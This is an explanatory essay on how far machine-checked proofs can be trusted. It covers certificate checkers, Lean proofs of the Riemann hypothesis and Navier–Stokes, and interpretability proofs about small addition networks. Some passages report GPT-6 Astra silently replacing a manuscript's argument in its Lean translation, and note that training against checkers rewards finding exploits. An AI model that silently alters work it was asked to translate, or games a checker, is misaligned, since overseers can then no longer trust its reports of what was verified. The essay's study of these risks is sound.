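The certificate has two steps. The first shows that x must be true, because if it were false, condition 1 would require y and condition 2 would forbid it. The second shows that the four conditions can't all be true, because if x is true, condition 3 requires y and condition 4 forbids it. Each step lists the earlier conditions to use, so the checker doesn't have to search and can be simple enough to verify.

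Philipp found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers that could make them accept or report something false. His own verified checker rejected all five fake certificates in a planned attack on it. However, an altered version that printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof still passed verification, because the correctness proof covered the checker's decision but not the code that reported it. The agents then extended the proof to cover that code.

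In another case, two programs split a specially written symbol differently, and the system certified a false claim. The agents' own tests had shown complete success, but an independent reviewer found the error by constructing a counterexample.

Philipp's main protection is having two separately written checkers for most kinds of certificate. The checks on Alpöge's proof used the same precaution on a larger scale, with several teams, programming languages and methods. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* quotes Sutherland's estimate that the probability of something being wrong is "approximately zero". This is hard to dispute for an accidental error, which would have to get past checkers that differ in code and design, two of which have correctness proofs. Deliberate exploits are the greater concern, since training a system to pass a checker rewards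 finding them, but the export and the isolated build remove the easiest ways to carry one out.

### What consistency alone would secure

Some people doubt that infinite sets exist at all, and may therefore doubt a proof that uses them freely. For the Riemann hypothesis, they can make do with a much weaker assumption. In 2002, Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. Let σ be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n,

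σ ≤ H + eᴴ · ln H.

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right side of the inequality is about 28.32. A finite calculation could identify any n that violated the inequality, so the claim that it holds for every n is a Π₁ statement. By Hilbert's argument for such statements, a Lean proof of the claim guarantees that it is true as long as Lean's logic is consistent, even if the infinite sets in that logic describe nothing.

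The consistency of Lean's logic doesn't protect against faulty software. A derivation that exploits a bug in the kernel isn't a proof in that logic, so its conclusion could be false even if the logic is consistent.

### Whether an unsurveyable proof gives knowledge

Philosophers began to argue about such proofs after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and took the smallest one. They showed that it must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that one could shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours, and extend the colouring to the original, which contradicts the assumption that the original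 needs five. The computer took more than a thousand hours, and no person could repeat its work by hand.

In a 1979 article, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can go through it and see that it is right. Nobody can do that with the computer's part of this proof. People believe the result because they have evidence that the computer and its program work, just as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem is known partly by experience, whereas philosophers had usually thought that mathematical knowledge was a priori, or independent of experience.

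Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Simon, a brilliant Martian mathematician. Simon first publishes ordinary proofs. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long to write out, and the other Martians accept them because Simon has always been right. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same logical form as appealing to Simon, although there is better evidence that computers are reliable.

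Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that the empirical element was not new, because mathematicians have always relied on long calculations and assumed that whoever did them was careful. The same year, Paul Teller argued that surveying a purported proof is a way to find out whether it is a proof. On his view, a proof too long to survey can still be a proof, but people need other means of checking it.

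Tyler Burge went further in 1998 and argued that someone who learns a theorem from a computer can know it a priori. He compared this to relying on memory in a long proof. A person who reaches the last line has to remember the early ones, but her memory only preserves those results. Her justification for the theorem is the proof itself, which has no premises about her memory. Burge thought that perceiving another person's words, or a computer's output, can play a similar role. On his account, people are entitled to accept an intelligible message that appears to come from a rational source unless they have reason to doubt it.

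The last condition is the difficult one for the Riemann proof. Anyone who knows about the kernel bug or Trail of Bits' "proof" of Fermat's last theorem has reason to doubt a bare report that Lean accepted a proof. They can answer that doubt by citing nanoda's run, the list of axioms and the isolated build, but these are facts about what happened on particular machines. Tymoczko therefore seems right about the kind of evidence people have for this theorem.

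The evidence for a formal proof that an AI system cannot interpret may be no worse than the evidence for a proof on paper. Xataka cites the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, and twelve referees spent four years on it before reporting that they were "99% certain". Hales then led a project to verify the proof by machine, which finished in 2014.

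Like Simon, Claude produces results that other people can't follow, but the comparison also fails in an important way. The Lean and Mathlib communities didn't accept the proof because of Claude's record. They had it checked by programs that are independent of Claude and small enough for people to study. The four-colour theorem has had similar checking since 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of it in the proof assistant Coq. As *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* notes, that proof still runs a large calculation as a compiled program, but Coq has verified the program.

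A proof from 2016 was harder to survey than any of these. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible only up to n = 7,824. They turned the question into conditions like those in Philipp's example. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two conditions, that at least one of the numbers is red and that at least one is blue. The solver's proof that no such colouring exists for n = 7,825 takes up about 200 terabytes.

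Every step of that proof is as simple as the two steps in the example, and nobody has found a shorter reason why 7,825 is the limit. Drat-trim, one of the checkers Philipp found to be faulty, is widely used for proofs in the same format. Luís Cruz-Filipe and Peter Schneider-Kamp had already reported in 2017 that a checker they had verified in Coq accepted the result, so the result doesn't depend on drat-trim.

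The 200-terabyte proof may never become surveyable, but Alpöge's might, because it develops an idea mathematicians know from Stepanov and he expects others to simplify it "massively", perhaps very soon. If they do, people will also have the kind of knowledge Tymoczko thought was missing.

### The Clay Institute and a rival proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reports that, under the institute's rules, the proof must appear in a suitable publication, two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. A Lean library on a personal website doesn't obviously meet the first condition, no matter how many proof checkers accept it.

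By early December, the institute had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia. He called the announcement "of historic significance" and expected that understanding the result would take time.

On the day Alpöge published his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another proof, by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher who had worked on it for twelve years without AI. Masullo's manuscript is 940 pages long, short enough for specialists to read. It has no Lean version, and according to thezvi, Masullo considers it far from ready and acknowledges a number of problems in it.

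## The Navier–Stokes proof whose formal and written versions differ

Alpöge published almost no written argument with his Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Ten weeks earlier, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI had released both a 166-page manuscript and a Lean formalisation of its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which also carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Few mathematicians thought the manuscript was wrong, because Lean had accepted the formalisation. But in October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the manuscript and the Lean code contain different arguments.

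### What OpenAI claimed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of density 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of the moving fluid. The second equation rules out compression.

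Nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces that it can. A smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward and stretches "like spaghetti". Its speed grows without bound while its energy stays finite.

A much simpler equation shows why this is hard to achieve. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate x′ = x² + f, where f is an outside push. We can choose any x that becomes infinite at time 1 and then work out the push it needs. For x = 1/(1 − t)², the push is 2/(1 − t)³ − 1/(1 − t)⁴, which also becomes infinite, so this example is not interesting. For x = 1/(1 − t), both x′ and x² equal 1/(1 − t)², so they cancel and x becomes infinite with no push. OpenAI describes a similar balance in its vortex, where the terms for acceleration,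 pressure and viscosity become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements, A to D. OpenAI claims to have proved that, both in infinite space (C) and in a space that repeats periodically (D), there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. The manuscript needs to prove that a solution blows up and that it is the only solution, because a different solution with the same starting flow and force might stay smooth.

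About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found the argument in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that the Lean version is 616,000 lines long and that, as far as anyone had said publicly, no person had read the whole manuscript. The mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he also doubted anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side" (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*).

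### A formal statement with the wrong meaning

As with the Riemann hypothesis, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, in this case the Clay Institute's. If it does, the theorem is true whatever the manuscript contains. A reader who wants to rely on the manuscript's lemmas also has to check that the manuscript describes the proof in the code.

An earlier formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem, unconnected with OpenAI's, shows how a formal statement can go wrong. Tomas Skrivan and Mirek Olšák criticized it in January in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), a thread on the Lean community's forum. The file defined a solution as a package of a velocity, a pressure, a region of space and a time T up to which the solution lasts. The equations had to hold at every point of the region. The file's author had entered a default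 region, apparently believing that users could not then change it, but Lean lets users replace a default.

Olšák used this mistake to prove that no solution ever breaks down:

1. Suppose a solution breaks down at time T, so that no solution lasts longer.
2. Keep its velocity and pressure, but replace the region with the empty set and T with T + 1.
3. The equations hold at every point of the empty set, because it has no points.
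4. The new package therefore counts as a solution that lasts longer, which contradicts the first line.

Lean accepted the proof, which is only a few lines long. Another mistake in the file allowed Olšák to prove that no solution lasts for ever, because the definition required T to be infinite but also made it a real number, which is always finite. Both proofs are correct, but they rely on mistakes in the file and establish nothing about fluids.

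Skrivan then posted a better draft, adding that he should still check it against the Clay Institute's wording. It left out the requirement that the starting velocity satisfy ∇·u = 0. That omission makes the breakdown statement easy to prove. Suppose the starting velocity is smooth but piles up fluid somewhere. Any solution has to satisfy ∇·u = 0 at every later moment, and a smooth flow can't stop piling up fluid instantly. No smooth solution therefore starts from that velocity, so the draft's version of statement C is true for a reason that doesn't involve a vortex or infinite speed.

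A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) presumed that somebody had carefully checked OpenAI's statement for mistakes of this kind, but as of 20 September Gamburd had found no announcement of an outside check. OpenAI's description of its code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, points readers to instructions for comparator, which can rule out a substituted statement, as it did for Alpöge's theorem. People still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

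### Comparing the manuscript with the code

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined whether the code matches the manuscript. They first gave GPT-6 Astra some easy proofs and asked it to write them in Lean.

One was a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. It relied on factorising p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The first factor is also negative for every x below 1. The model's Lean proof used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so Lean's acceptance of that proof does not support the original argument.

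In another trial, the written proof was correct but the model replaced it anyway. The theorem is that the diagonal entries of A² never have a negative sum when A is a symmetric matrix. The written proof changes coordinates so that A becomes diagonal, then adds up the squares of the diagonal entries. The Lean proof adds up the squares of all the entries of the original A. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the written proof gives 3² + (−1)² = 10 and the Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10.

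Bastounis and colleagues compared lines from the manuscript of OpenAI's proof with the closest Lean theorems they could find. They did some of this by hand and also asked GPT-6 Astra to point out discrepancies. Their prompts were leading, because they told the model that they feared a mistranslation, but the formulas they found are public, so anyone can compare them.

The first mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation Nφ = F. Here F is a periodic function of two variables, N is the derivative in a fixed direction, and φ is the unknown. The manuscript bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version needs the first m + 5.

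The manuscript gets its number by splitting F into waves. With m + 4 derivatives bounded, a wave of frequency k has size at most about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives multiplies this by up to kᵐ, and undoing N multiplies it by at most another k, which leaves 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so the total behaves like 1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + …, which is finite. The Lean proof uses 1/k⁴ instead, so it needs one more derivative. The manuscript's count looks sound, but Lean hasn't checked it. The final theorem doesn't depend on this stronger bound, because the Lean proof reaches it with the weaker one.

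The other mismatch is in the proof that there is only one solution. Both versions take the difference between two supposed solutions and try to show that it is zero. On the way, they bound the effect of pressure near the edge of a ball of radius R:

| Version | Bound |
|---|---|
| Manuscript | (C/R) × [(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)] |

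C is a constant, B measures the size of the difference in and around the ball, and A measures how sharply it varies there. The last terms of the two bounds agree once the manuscript's factor of 1/R is multiplied in, but the rest differs because A appears only in the Lean bound. According to Bastounis and colleagues, the manuscript cites a published theorem about certain operators, while the Lean proof uses an easier case of that theorem, which requires an extra derivative and so introduces A. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the manuscript's holds only at almost every moment.

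Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. They conclude that the manuscript needs the same peer review as any other paper. They present only two mismatches but expect more, and they think substantial ones are very likely in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

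Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it leaves the manuscript without the support people thought the code gave it. OpenAI had described the code only as formalising "the results presented in" the manuscripts, and had not claimed that it formalised their arguments.

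### Why a translation drifts from its source

The way models write Lean makes such mismatches likely. A model drafts a formal proof using the manuscript as a guide, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. If a step in the manuscript is false, Lean will reject any faithful translation of it, so the model can succeed only by changing the argument.

Translating the Lean proof back into English would give a new text, but someone would have to check that translation too. AI models can do some of the checking, as GPT-6 Astra did for Bastounis and colleagues, but they can also miss many errors. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had formalised 26 mathematics textbooks in about 500,000 lines of Lean. AI models had done most of the checks on whether the translations kept their meaning. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack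 McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, could not find any of those statements without a fatal error.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that perfect translation is impossible in principle. They imagine a textbook that takes an equation with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the least number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which is trivial if r exists. But if the equation is x + y = n, then x = n, y = 0 is always a solution, so there is no such least number and r is undefined. Lean's function for the least member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation would therefore give n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean would accept the theorem even though r is undefined in the textbook.

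To avoid this, a translator has to determine whether such an n exists. No program can do this for every equation, even with an oracle that can determine whether any ordinary program halts. For any particular n, the oracle could determine whether a search for a solution would ever stop. But if every n had a solution, the translator would have to check one n after another forever.

This result rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, which is a very high standard. Authors normally prove that an object exists before they use it, and a translator can reject a definition when it finds no such proof. Meta's textbooks are better evidence of how far current systems fall short, because Lean users quickly spotted many of the mistakes in them.

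### Fermat's last theorem in 13 million lines

Lean can also check a proof that people already understand. Around the start of September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the size of Mathlib. They followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof.

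The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. The platform keeps a map of which theorems depend on which others and a description of each theorem in ordinary language. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Peng's only mathematical input was occasional instructions, such as which part to finish first.

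The statement is much easier to check than the Navier–Stokes one because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Comparator also confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib.

Checking Anthropic's claim that the code follows the known proof would require the kind of comparison that Hansen's team made for OpenAI. The answer matters less here because mathematicians had checked Wiles's proof themselves. In 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a gap in his first version, which took him about a year to repair, partly with Richard Taylor's help. The printed proof would be just as trustworthy if the Lean version took a different route. OpenAI's manuscript had no such history of checking and got most of its credibility from the code.

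Kevin Buzzard, who has led a community effort to formalise the theorem since 2024, told Anthropic that these techniques will help root out errors in the mathematical literature. To do that, a translator has to report the repairs it makes. If it corrected a factorisation without saying so, as GPT-6 Astra did with the polynomial, the Lean proof would be valid but the error would remain in print.

### Truth without understanding

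Twenty-five Fields medallists published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September. In a passage that Bastounis and colleagues quote, the medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas.

James Maynard of Oxford, one of the signatories, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of OpenAI's proof. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research. He complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, but thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

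Chuma and colleagues call results like this "verified yet rootless". They start from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people can't fully put into words. If nobody has that knowledge of a proof, people can check it but will find it hard to teach it, extend it or judge its importance. As evidence, they cite Terence Tao's observation that the people who prompt an AI model to a solution often can't answer questions about it or give talks on it, and that fewer seminars, collaborations and newcomers follow than after an ordinary breakthrough. This is one mathematician's impression, and nobody has yet measured the effect.

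Gamburd writes that for three centuries, apart from a few contested exceptions, at least one mathematician understood every result that had been certified. Mathematicians used √−1 long before Hamilton, and Boole's method long before Hailperin, which suggests there were more exceptions. But Boole could at least follow each line of his own calculations, and nobody has reported doing that with the OpenAI manuscript.

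These cases also show that an explanation can come after the proof. Tao recently explained the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł has shortened a 49-page AI proof. Grant Sanderson, in a guest post on Tao's blog that Chuma and colleagues quote, wrote that every AI-generated proof "is born an unsolved exposition problem". Mathematicians can work on that problem if they have the time and a reason to.

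Proofs found with AI don't always need explaining afterwards. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI models in their own work on fluid equations, which they made public just before OpenAI's announcement. According to Gamburd, Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. He had spent a year on the problem and could say which ideas mattered, information that Gómez-Serrano found missing from OpenAI's manuscript.

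The differences between the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof make it harder to explain, because someone who rewrites the manuscript can't assume that Lean has checked a particular lemma. But if a lemma turns out to be wrong, she knows that the code contains another way to reach the theorem.

OpenAI responded to the medallists by setting up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and publish new results. NPR reports that the group has no say in how fast the company pursues those results. On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and released the output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space a thin needle can sweep out as it turns. The exponential time hypothesis proposes a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem.

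The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. Proving this is part of another of the Clay Institute's problems. OpenAI has not released the proof. According to Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct. Other mathematicians therefore can't yet check the statement, the proof or the explanation.

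## A small network that adds with trigonometry, and proofs about it

The numbers inside a neural network have no definitions, unlike the symbols in a Lean proof. Researchers have interpreted these numbers most thoroughly in a small transformer that does one kind of addition, and they have used interpretations of similar networks to prove how accurate those networks are.

### Addition as rotation

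In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network first uses attention to combine information from the two numbers, which are at different places in its input. A middle layer of 512 neurons follows. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces it with 0 if it is negative, a rule called ReLU. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

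The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised them but did badly on the others. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. It can't have memorised the answers to pairs it had never seen, so it must have had some method for computing them.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the method treats numbers as angles. It uses a few frequencies, each a whole number k that sets an angle w = k × 360°/113. For each frequency, there are three steps:

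1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which place a on a circle at the angle wa. Do the same with b.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b):

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, compute

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score for c is a weighted sum of these last cosines over all the frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The network never has to subtract 113, because 113 steps round the circle lead back to the same point.

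For 3 + 4 modulo 5, take w = 72°. Then 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°, and step 2 gives

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59.

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle that represents 2. The table gives each answer's score for this frequency and for a second one with 144° per step.

| Answer c | 72° per step | 144° per step | Total |
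|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The correct answer scores highest on either frequency alone, but its lead is much bigger on the total, because different frequencies put different wrong answers next to the right one. With 113 numbers the network needs this bigger lead, since on any single circle some wrong answer is only 3.2° from the right one and scores 0.998 instead of 1.

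### How well this reading fits the network

Nanda and colleagues found that the network's vectors for the 113 numbers consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and that later parts of the network use only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). They fitted the formula for the score, with one adjustable weight per frequency, to all 1.4 million scores the network can produce. The fitted formula accounted for 95% of the variation in those scores.

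They also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so most of what the formula leaves out seems to be noise. They then replaced the output of each of 433 of the 512 neurons with a simple expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

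These changes to the network show that it uses the waves rather than merely containing them. For step 2, however, the experiments show that products such as cos(wa) cos(wb) come out of the middle layer but don't explain how neurons that only add their inputs and set negative results to zero produce them.

### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes similar networks trained to add modulo 59, and calls the method above the Clock. The researchers thought that the Clock relies on attention for its multiplications. In some of the networks, they fixed the attention so that it only averages the vectors for a and b, and these networks still learned to add correctly.

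Zhong and colleagues concluded that such networks use another method, the Pizza, which works with the midpoint between the points for a and b. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the midpoint lies in the direction 252°, halfway between 216° and 288°, at a distance of cos 36° = 0.81 from the centre. Doubling the direction gives 504°, which is the same as 144°, the angle for 2. In general, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

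and the score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

(If the first cosine is negative, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, but after doubling this makes no difference.)

The second factor in the score is the Clock's score. The first factor shrinks every score when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the method gives 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 the same scores. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The networks make up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to its main circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and with six it got all of them.

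Because of the first factor, researchers can look for the Pizza in the scores. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the correct answer showed no clear dependence on a − b. As Zhong and colleagues gave attention more influence, the networks switched fairly sharply from one pattern to the other. However, in about two thirds of their one-layer networks, the vectors for the numbers didn't form good circles. Some formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyze in detail later. The networks they compared all scored 100% on pairs held back from training, so nobody could have told the methods apart by checking answers.

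Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two methods. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks and examined the numbers that enter its middle layer. For the neurons of a single frequency, these numbers formed a filled disc of midpoints, as in a Pizza network, whereas the Clock would have put them on the edge of a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same similarity in statistics on hundreds of circuits, and argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

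Both sides accept the circles and the general form of the scores. They disagree about the step in between, where Nanda and colleagues' account had a gap. Boole's algebra needed only some interpretation that makes every step true, even one Boole didn't have in mind. But an interpretation of a network is a claim about what that network computes, so two conflicting interpretations can't both be right, even if both predict every answer.

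Some readings are compatible because one is less detailed than the other. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, the earlier paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken and others, 2025) found that all these networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders on division by several smaller numbers. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and together they determine it. This description could fit both the Clock and the Pizza.

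### Checking every input

Someone who only wants to know whether the network adds correctly doesn't need any of these interpretations. She can run it on all 12,769 pairs and compare its answers with the true sums. This would prove its exact accuracy even if the network's numbers had no meaning.

Checking every input stops being possible when there are too many. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. That gives 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. They used four numbers because that was the most for which they could feasibly check every case. Each further number multiplies the cases by 64. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs that are only twenty pieces long, far more than the number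 of atoms in the observable universe.

### Using an interpretation to shorten a proof

Gross and colleagues found that their networks use attention to pick the largest number. A transformer divides its attention among the numbers in the input, and in these networks each number gets about 3.4 times as much as a number one smaller would. The network then copies whichever number gets the most attention into its answer. For the input 12, 7, 50, 49, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest.

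To turn this into a proof, they wrote a program that computes a number from a network's weights. They proved that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

The interpretation shows which cases the program can skip. For example, the input 12, 7, 50, 49 contains four different numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that the network gets this input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, which keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 49, and contain at most one other number from the original. The program then has to handle roughly 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴.

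Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume that the most harmful one is present. In general, the program assumes the worst case for any part of the network that the interpretation doesn't explain.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
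| Check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full interpretation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks' real accuracy is 99.92% in every row, so the shortest proof in the table misses almost 30 percentage points of it.

A wrong interpretation can't make such a proof unsound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging explanations of networks in general, and describes the program as a verifier that takes the weights and the explanation as inputs. Like the certificate for a greatest common divisor, the explanation doesn't have to come from a trusted source. If it is wrong, the program makes worst-case assumptions about more of the network, which lowers the bound, but the bound is still true.

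The quality of a bound is therefore evidence about the interpretation. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof methods and found that the shorter ones generally relied on more understanding. They measured understanding by counting how many numbers are still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully once the interpretation's structure is assumed. This count is about a billion for the check of every input and about 8,000 for the shortest proof in the table. They also looked at proofs that assume attention depends on size alone. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks that fit this assumption more closely.

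But a loose bound doesn't show that an interpretation is wrong. Suppose a calculation contains a hundred errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the errors typically add up to about 10 in either direction. Without information about the signs, though, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of a network's matrices separately, the worst combination of the small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. If so, a person could understand everything systematic about a network and still be unable to prove much about it.

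### The middle layer as an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues filled the gap in step 2 for networks with fixed attention in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). They found that each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own angle φ. The neuron receives cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), multiplied by a factor that all neurons of that frequency share, and replaces this input with 0 if it is negative. It then multiplies the result by cos(wc + 2φ) and adds it to the score for c.

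The angles φ are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over the whole circle, and its value is known exactly:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)).

So the cosine in step 3 comes out of the sum, although no single neuron multiplies cos(wa) by cos(wb).

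Yip and colleagues ran the layer on every input and found that the rectangles miss the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Their compact proof, whose length grows only in proportion to the size of the layer, guarantees that the error is below 48% for the best frequency and below 70% for the worst. They attribute the gap between the measured errors and these bounds to their incomplete understanding of how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. The reading also doesn't fit every network equally well. It requires each neuron's input and output frequencies to match, and this held for all neurons in 100 of 151 networks with different random starting points.

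Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in their main network's total scores, while the Pizza formula explained 86%, even though the network was supposedly a Pizza. This is because each neuron also responds weakly to twice its main frequency. This weaker response favours the right answer most strongly when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza is weak, so it evens out the scores. A formula can therefore fit a network's outputs very well and still be wrong about how the network produces them.

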